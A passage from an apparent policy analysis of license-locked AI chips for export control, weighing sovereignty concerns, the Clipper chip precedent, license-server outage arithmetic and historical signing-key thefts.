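Allies of the United States have their own reasons to worry. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman argues that letting BIS, or companies acting under its authority, track and disable chips abroad would transfer enormous power to the United States. Kellerman compares this to the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. The jet needs American maintenance, software updates and intelligence data, which Washington could cut off, although rumors that it contained a secret kill switch were wrong. A company whose chips need a new license every week would be in much the same position.

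CSIS says Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from or reconsidered F-35 purchases, partly over American control through embedded software and partly over rising costs. It predicts that locked or tracked chips would likewise push buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe toward other suppliers. In India, *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026) describes remote shutdown as a threat to national sovereignty, but notes there is no widely documented case of a chipmaker admitting that it disabled chips already in use over an export violation.

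For AI chips, the loss of foreign buyers remains a prediction. There appears to be no public case outside China of a customer changing an order for fear of a kill switch, and most customers would have trouble finding a substitute. The European Union's Chips Act commits €43 billion toward raising Europe's share of global chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 percent by 2030, but Kellerman cites a forecast of only 11.7 percent. This lack of alternatives protects Nvidia's sales for now, but it also means that a foreign customer who objected to the lock would probably have to accept it.

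### The comparison with digital rights management

Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, doubts that the lock would hold, for a different reason. He compares license-locked chips to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that film and game publishers use to restrict what customers can do with their copies. In both cases, the seller relies on the product to enforce rules against the customer who has it, and that customer can take it apart in private and try one attack after another.

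Rohlf expects a state to extract the firmware, search it for flaws, and try to steal the source code from the manufacturer. The manufacturer might fix a flaw the attackers had exploited, but the attackers would have the chips and no reason to install the update. CNAS had cited Apple's Secure Enclave, the iPhone's protected security hardware, as a design that has largely withstood attacks. Rohlf replies that a country that needs AI chips would invest far more in an attack than anyone spends on unlocking phones.

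Rohlf considers a lock worthwhile only if breaking it is very expensive and the cost grows with each additional chip. Petrie's thousands of security blocks, proposed a year later, are meant to pass that test, which the firmware lock almost certainly fails. The DRM comparison also suggests that, if Rohlf is right about the attackers, the lock would mainly burden lawful owners. A smuggler who breaks it no longer needs the issuer, while a company that obeys the rules has to keep renewing its licenses and suffers whenever the system fails.

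### What the Clipper chip shows

Reber's historical evidence is the Clipper chip, which CNAS had used as an example of the kind of design to avoid. The US government announced it in April 1993 as an encryption chip for telephones and other communications equipment. The National Security Agency designed its cipher and kept it secret. The plan went by the name of key escrow, because the government would hold a copy of a key for every chip. It worked as follows:

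1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret "unit key". Two federal agencies each stored half of that key.
2. When two people began a call, their devices agreed on a session key, which encrypted that call only.
3. The caller's chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key. It sent this copy to the other chip in a 128-bit block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, along with its serial number and a 16-bit checksum (a short number calculated from other data to detect errors). The receiving chip would decrypt nothing until it had accepted a valid field.
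4. An investigator tapping the line could read the serial number from the field, ask the two agencies for their halves of the unit key, recover the session key and listen to the call.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested the third step on a prototype card. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) explains that the receiving chip doesn't know the caller's unit key, so it can't tell whether the field really contains the session key. It can only check the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a field of random bits has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could have their own chip test random fields until it accepted one, then send that one. The conversation would be properly encrypted and the other person's chip would behave normally, but an investigator would find only random bits where the session key should have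 been.

Two cooperating users could avoid even this search. The receiver's device could generate a valid field itself and feed it to its own chip, so neither device would send a field over the line.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from June 1994, played down the result. It quoted Blaze's own draft, in which he conceded that a 28-minute search was too slow for setting up a phone call. That delay would matter less for an email or a stored file. NIST added that anyone who wanted to escape wiretaps could more easily use a different encryption product. It also said that government researchers had known the feature could be defeated and had accepted this.

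Blaze's experiment supports part of Nvidia's argument, because it shows that one outside researcher can find a way around a government-promoted hardware control within about a year, even if specialists designed it and the authorities vouch for it. It doesn't support Reber's claim that such controls are a gift to hostile outsiders. Blaze's draft said that none of his methods let an attacker read encrypted traffic. The flaw let users escape the government's access but gave strangers no power over those users. The equivalent with AI chips would be an owner running a chip without a license. That would defeat the purpose of the lock, as Rohlf fears, but it wouldn't stop anyone else's chips from working. The same trick also wouldn't work on Petrie's designs, because they check a digital signature that is far too long to guess.

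*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) argues that key escrow would have failed even if the Clipper chip had been sound, partly because the government would have had to protect a growing database of users' keys, a very attractive target for eavesdroppers. The paper describes this as a fundamental problem with the plan but doesn't report that anyone stole the keys. A license issuer's signing key would be a similar target for outsiders.

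The other reason was cost. Clipper required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt communications for almost nothing. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around it, a telephone device that sold for over $1,000, and the government had agreed to buy a significant quantity as an incentive. By the end of the decade officials had given up on key escrow. CSIS adds that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives on privacy grounds and that American companies lost business. This supports Nvidia's warning about trust, but Clipper was voluntary and its customers could easily get encryption elsewhere, whereas no software can substitute for an H100.

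### Secret back doors and open licenses

In much of his statement, Reber objects to "secret" back doors and to controls that can disable a GPU without its user's knowledge or consent. Supporters of operating licenses don't propose these. A regulator could publish the rules, the circuit design and the length of each license, and keep only the signing key secret. Buyers would then know about the lock before they paid. Clipper was less open. The government announced the plan publicly but classified the cipher and much of the protocol, so Blaze had to work out by experiment how the checksum behaved.

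The supporters' main reply to Nvidia is that a forged message can't switch off a license-locked chip, because the chip stops only when a renewal hasn't arrived. With a conventional kill switch, an attacker who can forge the "off" command can stop the chip at once.

This answers the charge of secrecy and removes one method of attack, but it does little for an owner whose license isn't renewed. Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Petrie's firmware design would have no such remote control, but the chip would need a new license from the issuer after every 6.6 days of use. Owners would know this when they bought the chip and could store a few licenses in advance. The issuer could still stop a chip within days by withholding new licenses. Publishing the arrangement also doesn't remove the single point of failure, since every owner would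 still depend on the same issuer.

Reber does accept remote features that the user controls, such as software for finding or erasing a lost phone. An operating license could meet that standard only if the owner could turn it off, but then a smuggler could too. No redesign removes this conflict, because the license is useful to a regulator only if whoever holds the chip can't turn it off.

The two sides therefore disagree on three questions of fact. The first is how often the system would fail, and whether the failures would last longer than the licenses owners had in reserve. The second is who could seize control of it. A thief with the signing key could license smuggled chips, and an attacker who destroyed the key could leave lawful owners without renewals. The third is how whoever lawfully controls the system would use it. CNAS has in mind smugglers and narrowly targeted controls, while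 Kellerman expects Washington to gain power over every country that buys the chips.

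## What happens to lawful users when the license server fails

No regulator has run a license server for AI chips, so there is no record of how often one fails. Software companies have run similar systems for about twenty years, and several have accidentally locked out paying customers for between a few hours and ten days. An AI chip with one spare 6.6-day license would have kept running through most of those failures, as long as it stayed on. A failure is a much bigger problem for a chip that restarts partway through it, and under Petrie's 2025 design, the chip's owner couldn't have prepared by storing licenses.

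### How many chips an outage stops

Suppose that each license lasts for a time L, that owners renew only when the current license runs out, and that renewal dates are spread evenly. At any moment, the time left on a chip's license is equally likely to be anything from zero to L. An outage of length D stops every chip that had less than D left, which is a fraction D/L of them. With the 6.6-day (158-hour) licenses of the 2024 design, a 15-hour outage stops

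15 ÷ 158 ≈ 9.5 percent of the chips.

If every owner keeps a reserve of licenses that lasts for a time B, no chip stops until the outage outlasts B. After that, the fraction of chips stopped is (D − B)/L, up to 100 percent, where D is the length of the outage and L is how long one license lasts. With one spare 6.6-day license per chip, the server could stay down for 6.6 days before the first chip stopped. An owner who always renews two days early also has a two-day reserve.

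Even with no reserve, the average loss is small. The chips stop one after another during the 15 hours, so a stopped chip is idle for 7.5 hours on average. Averaged across all chips, the loss is D²/2L, or about 43 minutes per chip. For a $25,000 chip with a useful life of five years, that time is worth about 40 cents. The loss grows with the square of the outage's length, so a 30-hour failure would cause four times the loss.

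However, servers commonly hold eight AI chips, and a large training job usually needs all its chips to run in sync. If the eight chips in each server had unrelated renewal dates, the 15-hour outage would stop at least one chip in 55 percent of servers, and a job spread over hundreds of chips would almost certainly lose some. Owners could give every chip in a job the same renewal date, which would bring the chance of an interruption back down to 9.5 percent, but an interrupted job would lose all its chips at once.

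### Wrong answers from a working server

A license server can harm lawful users even while it is running. In August 2007, the servers for Microsoft's anti-piracy program began marking genuine copies of Windows as counterfeit. Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007), named after the program, reports that the problem lasted nearly 20 hours, from about 3:30 PM Pacific time on Friday, August 24, to about 11:15 the next morning, and affected fewer than 12,000 systems worldwide.

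According to Microsoft's *So what happened?*, someone mistakenly sent unfinished code to the live servers, which then rejected valid requests. Engineers reversed the change in under 30 minutes. This fixed activation, the step that registers a new copy of Windows, but not the later validation checks, and Microsoft lacked the monitoring to notice that those were still failing.

Microsoft had designed the program to fail open, so every copy of Windows would pass if the servers were down. That didn't help, because the servers were running but returning wrong results. One reader asked in the comments why Microsoft hadn't disconnected them during the repair, which seems to be what the design called for.

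Customers lost some visual effects, a speed-boosting feature, optional updates and part of the built-in malware removal, but their computers still worked. To fix the problem, each customer had to validate again on Microsoft's website. A software consultant in Germany said he had accused his son and his daughter's friend of stealing his license key. The owner of a halted AI chip might have just as much trouble telling a server fault from a deliberate refusal.

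If the issuer's software wrongly refused a renewal under Petrie's 2024 design, the licenses already on the chip would remain valid, and an owner with one spare would have at least 6.6 days to get the decision corrected. Systems that check more often leave less time. Macs can block a program within minutes of a certificate revocation, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020), which cites an accidental revocation that stopped some old HP printer software from working.

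The fault could also be in the chip. The 2024 paper suggests that a chip should compare several usage meters and discard the rest of its license if their readings differ. The 2025 paper suggests circuits that reset the usage allowance when they detect a voltage glitch, a common way of attacking chips. Both measures would make tampering harder, but a bad sensor or an unstable power supply might trigger them in a lawful data center. Petrie accepts that flaws in the security blocks could stop legitimate use, and expects engineers' existing methods for checking other circuits to limit that risk. Those methods need to work because a manufacturer can correct firmware with an update but can't rewire a chip it has sold.

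### Expired dates and certificates

VMware, which sells software for running virtual machines, had a licensing failure in 2008 that did not involve a license server. The license for its latest version expired when a machine's clock reached midnight on August 12, according to the chief executive's letter to customers, quoted in Campus Technology's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008). This happened because staff had forgotten to switch off a built-in time limit before release, according to VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008).

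Lowe (2008) pointed out in *Apparent Date/Time Issue With Update 2*, on the eve of the deadline, that virtual machines already running should be fine. But customers couldn't start new ones or move running ones to another server. VMware aimed to release a patch by 6 PM Pacific time that day and new installation files a day later. It said that many customers had found the problem but gave no number. When asked about an emergency licensing back door, VMware said there wasn't one. Customers could set their clocks back, at the risk of breaking databases and mail servers that needed the right time.

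Petrie's licenses count clock cycles and contain no dates, so a wrong date can't cause them to expire, but the systems around the chip may still depend on dates. NVIDIA reports that requests in its own licensing system fail if the client's and license server's clocks differ by more than 10 minutes, often because one machine missed the change to or from daylight saving time.

Operators can also forget when a digital certificate expires. These certificates are used to verify public keys, usually until a fixed date. Cyber Security News (2025) reports that a certificate behind two of Google's streaming devices, the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio, was valid from March 12, 2015 to March 9, 2025. When it expired, the devices failed authentication, and owners couldn't send video or music to them.

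9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage* (2025) reports that Google's corrected firmware was reaching devices on March 14. The repair took longer for owners who had reset their devices to factory settings, which Google had warned against. These owners also needed a new version of the phone app to set the device up again, according to Google (2025), and 9to5Google didn't report that version as widely available until March 19. Most owners therefore waited about five days and some waited ten. Google doesn't appear to have published the number of devices involved.

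Ten years is longer than the working life of most AI chips, but other certificates and license files may run out sooner. The license servers that Nvidia's customers host themselves now rely on a file that Nvidia says is valid for three years from the day of download, and each customer has to remember to replace it.

### Overloads, cloud outages and cut cables

On November 12, 2020, Mac users around the world found that their programs wouldn't open because an Apple server had failed. macOS uses this server to check whether a developer's certificate is still valid when a user opens an app. According to the Eclectic Light Company, the outage affected millions of users and lasted several hours. Apple's incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker says service fully recovered at 1:43 PM Pacific time.

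Apple blamed a wrong server setting that kept Macs from storing earlier answers, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Responds to macOS Privacy Concerns*. It also blamed an unrelated fault in the content delivery network, the servers that relay Apple's data.

Macs with no internet connection could still open apps during Apple's 2020 server outage. Apple had designed the check to let apps open if a Mac couldn't reach the server, but Macs that could reach the failing server kept waiting for a response. Developers quoted in Tsai's *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020) found that blocking the connection let apps open again. A fail-closed AI chip that needed a new license would stop whether the server was failing or unreachable.

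Apple apparently responded by letting Macs rely on a stored answer for half a day instead of five minutes, according to developers' accounts that Tsai collected. Lengthening a license would have the same effect. In a one-hour outage, every five-minute answer would expire, but only about 8 percent of the half-day answers would. Apple also promised stronger protection against server failures and a setting to opt out of the checks. Nine months later, The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) found no sign of further outages and no opt-out setting.

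Apple still depends on servers of this kind. Developers using 2026 versions of its software couldn't verify their own apps on their devices because a different Apple server was returning errors. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *ppq.apple.com returning 502 Bad Gateway*, an Apple engineer confirmed that some code can't run as trusted without that server.

A license issuer that rented its servers from a cloud company would also be exposed to that company's failures. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, had an outage that began late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, lasted roughly 15 hours, and disrupted more than a thousand companies. Faulty automation had erased the internet address record of a database service that many of Amazon's other services relied on.

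Engineers restored the database in about three hours, but a backlog caused much of the remaining delay. Amazon manages its physical servers through short leases, and many had lapsed. When the system tried to renew them all at once, the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to hold back other work so the system could catch up. A license issuer could face the same problem, and its outage could last well after the original fault was fixed.

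An attacker could deliberately cause an outage with a denial-of-service attack, which floods the license server with junk requests. The same arithmetic applies, except that the attacker chooses when the outage starts and how long it lasts. If chips ran on one-day licenses with no reserve, blocking renewals for 15 hours would stop about 63 percent of them. If each chip had a spare 6.6-day license, the attacker would have to block every delivery route for more than 6.6 days to stop any. That would be hard under the 2024 design, because the regulator could email the license files.

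Lawful customers' machines can also overload a server as it recovers. A sample log in NVIDIA's licensing guide shows a machine that can't reach its server retrying every 12 to 18 seconds. A million chips retrying at that rate would send roughly 67,000 requests a second. Engineers usually prevent this by making each machine wait longer after every failed attempt.

A cut network link is easier to plan for. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, to allow time to restore communication, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback.

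### When the company closes the service

Some services shut down permanently. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) create protected areas inside a processor, and Intel ran an attestation service that let outsiders check that such an area was genuine. Intel closed the original version of the service on April 2, 2025, after giving notice. Newer processors could switch to a replacement that lets companies do much of the checking themselves, but some older ones couldn't. Those older processors still worked as ordinary processors but had lost a security feature that their owners had paid for.

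If an operating-license service closed, owners would lose the use of the whole chip. If the manufacturer went bankrupt, the damage would depend on who held the signing key. In the 2024 design, the regulator holds it and could keep sending licenses without the manufacturer's servers, although there might be nobody left to fix the firmware. If the issuer itself closed, a successor would have to take over the key, or someone would have to unlock the chips before it closed.

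The issuer couldn't unlock the chips by issuing one very large final license. A license for five years of continuous running would cover about 2.8 × 10^17 clock cycles. That number would easily fit in a license file, but the chip would lose any unused cycles the first time its owner switched it off. Under the firmware design, the manufacturer could remove the license check with a final update, but only while it still had engineers and its signing key. The 2025 design puts the check in the circuitry, where no update can remove it.

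### Why restarts are the hard case

The D/L formula assumes that chips stay on throughout the outage. Real data centers lose power, replace parts and reboot machines that have crashed.

When a chip built to the 2024 design powers off, it loses whatever is left on its 6.6-day license, 3.3 days on average, and needs another license from its memory to run again. A spare license therefore covers either 6.6 days of running or one restart. An owner with one spare could get through a power cut during a server outage, but a second would leave the chip idle until the server came back.

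Shorter licenses lose less licensed time at each restart, only half a day on average for one-day licenses. But each license uses up one of the chip's limited fuse bits, and at one license a day, a hundred bits would last little more than three months. For chips without enough protected memory, Petrie's fallback is to request a new license at every boot, which would make every restart depend on the issuer.

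In the 2025 design, chips need the license server after every restart, because a license prepared before a restart is useless after it. If a data center lost power for one second at the start of a 15-hour license server outage, all its chips would be unusable for the full 15 hours, whether their licenses had been good for a day or a year. Backup batteries and generators would therefore matter much more than license length.

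Restarts could cause delays even when the server is healthy. As an illustration, take the issuer in Petrie's own example, which produces two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Suppose a power cut restarts 100,000 chips that have 1,000 blocks each. They need 100 million licenses, which would take

100,000,000 ÷ 23,148 ≈ 4,320 seconds, or 72 minutes.

This assumes that the issuer can devote all that capacity to one customer. In Petrie's example, other chips' renewals would already be using it, so the issuer would need about twice as much capacity to keep the wait to 72 minutes. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the wait would be 12 hours. These figures are not forecasts. The issuer could shorten the queue by adding signing machines, though each would need access to the signing key and would have to be protected.

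One of the paper's alternative block designs might solve the storage problem. It replaces the random nonce with the block's ID and a count of the licenses the block has used. Petrie offers this as protection against a faulty random number generator, but it also makes future nonces predictable, so an issuer could sign several licenses in advance. Each block would need about 2,000 bits of permanent memory for five years of daily licenses, and every block on the chip would have to work this way. Owners could then stockpile licenses, which random nonces prevent.

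Another of the alternatives becomes less secure when a chip restarts often. It uses no cryptography, and each license reveals 50 bits of a 10,000-bit secret that the issuer and the block share. Petrie allows for roughly 100 licenses over five years, assuming that the chip rarely restarts. A chip that restarted every day would reveal nearly the whole secret in that time, so the locks would be weakest for owners with unreliable power.

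### What Nvidia's virtual GPUs do without a server

An Nvidia virtual GPU that starts without a license runs at full speed for 20 minutes, then at reduced speed for the rest of the first 24 hours. One that already has a license can run without the server until the license expires, which takes up to a day by default. Administrators can set the license length anywhere from 10 minutes to seven days. Full speed returns once the GPU gets a license, although programs that started without one may need restarting.

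A virtual machine that shuts down abruptly may not return its license to the server. If its network settings have changed when it restarts, the server may treat it as a new machine and issue a second license. After a power cut, a company could run short of licenses it has paid for.

Customers who host their own license servers can link up to nine of them, so that another takes over when one fails. NVIDIA warns that if one server in a pair fails, the other is a single point of failure until someone repairs the first. A machine with no network connection can use a license file stored locally.

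Nvidia can make these allowances because it is only protecting its fees. Twenty minutes of unlicensed use by a customer costs the company very little. A regulator trying to stop a weapons program would have to be stricter.

### What each remedy costs in enforcement

Most remedies give a smuggler, or a lab the government is trying to halt, as much extra time as they give other users. The table applies the formulas above to several arrangements, assuming no chip restarts.

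| Licenses held by each chip | Stopped by a 15-hour outage | Stopped by a 10-day outage | Longest a chip can run after the issuer cuts it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day license, no spare | 63% | 100% | 1 day |
| 6.6-day license, no spare | 9.5% | 100% | 6.6 days |
| 6.6-day license, one spare | 0% | 52% | 13 days |
| 30-day license, no spare | 2% | 33% | 30 days |
| 6.6-day license, four spares | 0% | 0% | 33 days |

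Spare licenses protect lawful users better than long licenses do. A 30-day license and a set of five 6.6-day licenses let a chip run for about the same maximum time, but at any moment some chips' 30-day licenses are about to run out, while an owner with four spares always has at least 26 days left. Spares also survive restarts, unlike a long license. However, a chip can also run for at least 26 days after the issuer cuts it off.

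A thirty-three-day reserve seems acceptable if the aim is to deter smuggling, because that much use of a $25,000 chip is worth about $450, and few smugglers would buy a chip for that. The same reserve would be a serious weakness in an emergency halt, because a lab whose AI project had become dangerous could continue for a month. A regulator who wanted only to deter smuggling could allow large reserves, and the most common outages would then do lawful users little harm. A regulator who also wanted to halt AI development within days would have to keep reserves small and accept that some server failures would stop lawful work.

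Apple faced a similar choice. Macs used to keep their own list of revoked certificates, which Apple updated every couple of weeks, so malicious software could keep running for two weeks or more after Apple revoked its certificate. The online check cut that delay to minutes but made the 2020 failure possible.

Petrie would require attestation to stop owners from building up larger reserves than the rules allow, but this gives renewals another way to fail. If the attestation service went down, even a working license server would have to refuse everyone or suspend the rule.

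A local server helps when a network link fails. In the 2024 design, it could store licenses that the regulator had already signed and would be useful until they ran out. In the 2025 design, it would have to sign a license for each new nonce, so a signing key would have to be in the customer's building. A customer who got hold of that key could license any chip that accepted it.

Delivering licenses by hand weakens enforcement least, because the issuer still approves every license. It's practical for the firmware design, whose license files are small. At Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, the 2025 design would need about 1 gigabyte for 100,000 chips, which fits on a memory stick. But the chips would have to stay powered while the courier traveled, because a restart would replace the nonces and make the licenses unusable.

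Slowing a chip instead of stopping it helps lawful users only if the chip is still fast enough to be useful. RAND's figure, 1 percent of normal speed, is too low. At 50 percent, many businesses could keep operating, but a smuggled H100 would still be worth about $12,500 to its buyer.

If chips failed open, meaning they kept running when they couldn't reach the license server, most outages wouldn't harm lawful users. But this would also remove nearly all the enforcement, because a smuggler could keep using a chip by unplugging its network cable. Allowing only a one-day grace period after each startup wouldn't help much, because the smuggler could restart the chip every day.

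A chip could instead allow a fixed number of emergency starts over its lifetime and burn a fuse for each one. Fifty starts of one day each would let a data center restart after many badly timed power cuts, and would give a smuggler at most about $680 worth of computing. Neither of Petrie's designs includes such an allowance, and the security blocks would need permanent memory to support it. The allowance would also weaken an emergency halt, since a lab that had saved all fifty starts could keep computing for another seven weeks.

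## What an attacker gains by stealing or destroying the keys

Engineers can repair a failed license server, usually within days, but they can't take back a copied signing key or recreate one once every copy is destroyed. A smuggler would want to steal the issuer's key to sign licenses that keep smuggled chips running. A hostile government that wanted to shut down a rival's data centers would rather destroy the key. Theft is the better-documented danger, since thieves have taken signing keys from large technology companies several times in recent years, but destruction would hurt lawful owners far more.

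### Four kinds of attack

A thief who copies the issuer's signing key can make unlimited licenses for any chip that accepts it. The forgeries carry valid signatures, so the chip can't distinguish them from real licenses. The issuer may not discover the theft for a long time, because other people's chips keep working and an offline chip doesn't notify anyone when it accepts a license.

If an attacker destroys every copy of the key, nobody can make new licenses, and each chip stops working once it uses up the licenses it has. Petrie warns that under the 2025 design, the chips would never work again. A million new H100s, at about $25,000 each, would cost about $25 billion.

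Someone who steals the manufacturer's firmware key could change the licensing rule itself. The thief could sign firmware that leaves out the license check, or firmware that contains the thief's own public key, which would let the thief issue licenses. Unlocking chips this way is simple for someone who already has them. Taking over other people's chips is harder, because their owners would have to install the thief's update.

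An intruder who controls the license server but has no key can't forge licenses. The intruder can still withhold licenses from one company or country and let the victims think the server is faulty, whereas flooding the server or cutting its network link affects everyone. The intruder could also read license applications, which may state who owns each chip, where it is and what it's for.

| Attack | 2024 firmware design | 2025 security blocks |
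|---|---|---|
| Theft of the issuer's key | Forged licenses work until the chip gets firmware with a new public key | Forged licenses work for the life of the chip |
| Destruction of the issuer's key | Chips stop, but a firmware update can restore them | Chips stop permanently |
| Theft of the firmware key | Thief can remove the lock or replace the issuer | Lock still holds, though false firmware could keep licenses from reaching the blocks |
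| Control of the server only | Selective refusal, until the issuer delivers licenses another way | The same, but a chip that restarts stops at once |

### Why the firmware key matters most in the 2024 design

The 2024 design keeps the issuer's public key in the firmware, so however well the issuer protects its own key, anyone who can use the manufacturer's firmware key could take its place. That could be the manufacturer itself, a thief, a bribed employee or a blackmailer.

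The same power lets the manufacturer recover if the issuer loses its key, by sending out firmware with a new public key. But a smuggler who holds the stolen key has no reason to install the update, and the old firmware will go on accepting forged licenses. Petrie points out that owners can similarly exploit a firmware bug indefinitely on chips where they never install the fix. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists key revocation, so Nvidia could probably retire a stolen firmware key, but only on chips whose owners cooperate.

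*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes storing the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify. That prevents a thief from replacing the key, but if firmware still performs the license check, someone with the firmware-signing key could sign a version that skips it.

A stolen firmware key doesn't unlock a chip built to the 2025 design, but nobody can replace that design's issuer key if it is lost or stolen. After a theft, the issuer could keep signing licenses with a key that smugglers also have, or it could stop signing, which would shut down only the customers who had obeyed the rules. Continuing would clearly be better for those customers, but they would keep renewing licenses for years under a system that no longer restrained the smugglers.

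### Companies that lost signing keys

In early 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia. The group claimed to have a terabyte and published about 20 gigabytes, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. The published files included two code-signing certificates that Nvidia had used to mark drivers and other programs as its own. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers, and hackers used them to sign malware. A security consultant cited in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) expected Microsoft to add the certificates to its revocation list. Until then, administrators had to write their own rules to block them.

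Those certificates were for Windows software, so they wouldn't have let anyone rewrite a license check in a chip's firmware. The group's attempt to blackmail Nvidia is a closer parallel. According to a blog post by the security company Venafi, the group threatened to publish a folder of hardware files unless Nvidia released a firmware update removing the limits on cryptocurrency mining from all its 30-series graphics cards. If a chipmaker gave in to a similar demand to remove a license lock from chips it had sold, the blackmailer wouldn't need the firmware key.

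Thieves broke into the computer maker MSI's systems in March 2023 and, after a ransom demand, began publishing the stolen data, which included firmware keys (Help Net Security, *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*). Binarly (2023), a firmware security company, found private keys for signing the firmware of 57 products. It also found Boot Guard keys for 166 products. Boot Guard is an Intel feature that checks a computer's firmware at startup. Early press reports put the number of products with leaked Boot Guard keys at 116.

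Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* explains that Boot Guard relies on a fingerprint of the computer maker's public key, and that this fingerprint is programmed into the chip. Binarly warned that Boot Guard might no longer protect certain devices with 11th-, 12th- or 13th-generation Intel processors, including some from Lenovo and Supermicro. Security experts in Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* expected the leak to have long-lasting effects. Two years later, Boot Guard private keys from another computer maker, Clevo, turned up in a firmware update package, according to slides from UEFI DevCon (2025).

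The MSI leak is the best reason to worry about the firmware key. It exposed the kind of key the 2024 design depends on, and also showed what can happen when a chip permanently trusts one company's key, as in the 2025 design. A license issuer would probably guard its key better than MSI did, but in the 2024 design the chip manufacturer would have to be just as careful.

### The key that opened government mailboxes

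A year before Petrie proposed the firmware lock, a hacking group called Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key in much the way a smuggler would use a stolen issuer's key. The key could sign tokens, which are small files that prove a user has logged in. The group, which investigators link to the Chinese government, forged tokens with it and read other people's email. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

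Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts only, but a separate flaw made the forged tokens work for company and government accounts too. The hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, as well as 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They also reached the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department administers the export controls on AI chips. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key, but nine months later it still didn't know.

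The Microsoft key was seven years old when Storm-0558 used it. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but it was still changing these keys by hand, and that year it stopped changing them after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. A license issuer would also be tempted to stop changing its keys, since a botched change could stop its customers' chips. Under the 2025 design, the issuer would have to keep one key secret for as long as any chip in the batch was in use.

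Microsoft canceled the stolen key on June 24, eight days after the State Department's warning, and almost immediately saw the hackers try to get back in by phishing. It could do this because its own servers check the tokens. An issuer of offline licenses has no central server to check them, because each chip checks its own license and can't consult the issuer's records. The issuer therefore couldn't fully adopt one of the board's main recommendations, which is to record every token and reject any that isn't in the records. It could ask for attestation reports and look for chips that had used more licenses than it had granted, but a smuggler with forged licenses doesn't need to send those reports.

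### Outsiders inside official systems

Hackers have also exploited access that engineers built for the authorities. Between August 2004 and March 2005, intruders tapped about 100 phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. They used wiretapping functions that Ericsson had put into Vodafone's telephone switches for the police (Prevelakis and Spinellis, *The Athens Affair*).

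Vodafone hadn't bought the software for managing lawful wiretaps, but an upgrade in early 2003 had installed the wiretap code anyway. The management software would have kept a list of authorized taps, which an auditor could have compared with the taps actually running. Without it, Vodafone had no easy way to notice that someone was using the wiretap code. The intruders also altered the switches' software to hide what they were doing. Undelivered text messages eventually led Ericsson to discover the intrusion. The Greek authorities fined Vodafone €76 million, but as of 2007 nobody had identified the culprits.

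This resembles an attack on a chip's firmware more than the theft of an issuer's key. It also counts against CNAS's assurance that governments could require governance features in chips without using them right away. An inactive lock would still be in every chip, and there might not yet be an issuer to notice misuse.

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, got into at least nine US telecom companies. At several of them, it breached the systems that hold law enforcement's wiretap requests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that Chinese hackers had copied some of the information covered by court-ordered requests. A senior FBI official said the wiretap systems were only one of several targets, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much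 broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). In August 2025, CISA and its partners described overlapping activity by Chinese state hackers trying to keep long-term access to networks around the world (CISA, 2025).

The nearest equivalent is an intruder who can read applications on the license server but doesn't have the signing key. They could learn which companies and government laboratories were running large numbers of chips, and possibly where. The published accounts of Salt Typhoon describe spying and don't report that the group interrupted anyone's service. The hackers in the other four cases wanted secrets, a ransom, or the removal of a restriction. A country at war might well prefer to switch off its enemy's computers, but these cases provide little evidence about how likely such an attack is to succeed.

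### What AI adds to the threat

The Athens intruders needed rare programming skill, and Storm-0558 has been active for more than 20 years. AI systems that can find software flaws and carry out long attacks would let less experienced groups attempt similar operations. O'Gara and colleagues judged that models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave malicious actors only limited help with large-scale cyberattacks, though AI's abilities were growing. Those models date from 2024, so the judgment understates what an attacker could use now.

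Better AI would help an attacker search the issuer's server software for mistakes, study its staff and write convincing phishing messages, though it wouldn't make guessing a signing key practical. The issuer can use the same tools to find and fix flaws in its own servers, but it can't fix a flaw in the security blocks of chips it has already licensed. On Aarne and colleagues' timetable, locked chips wouldn't be widespread until the early 2030s, so their designers have to plan for attackers with much better AI than today's.

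### Vaults, backups and separate keys

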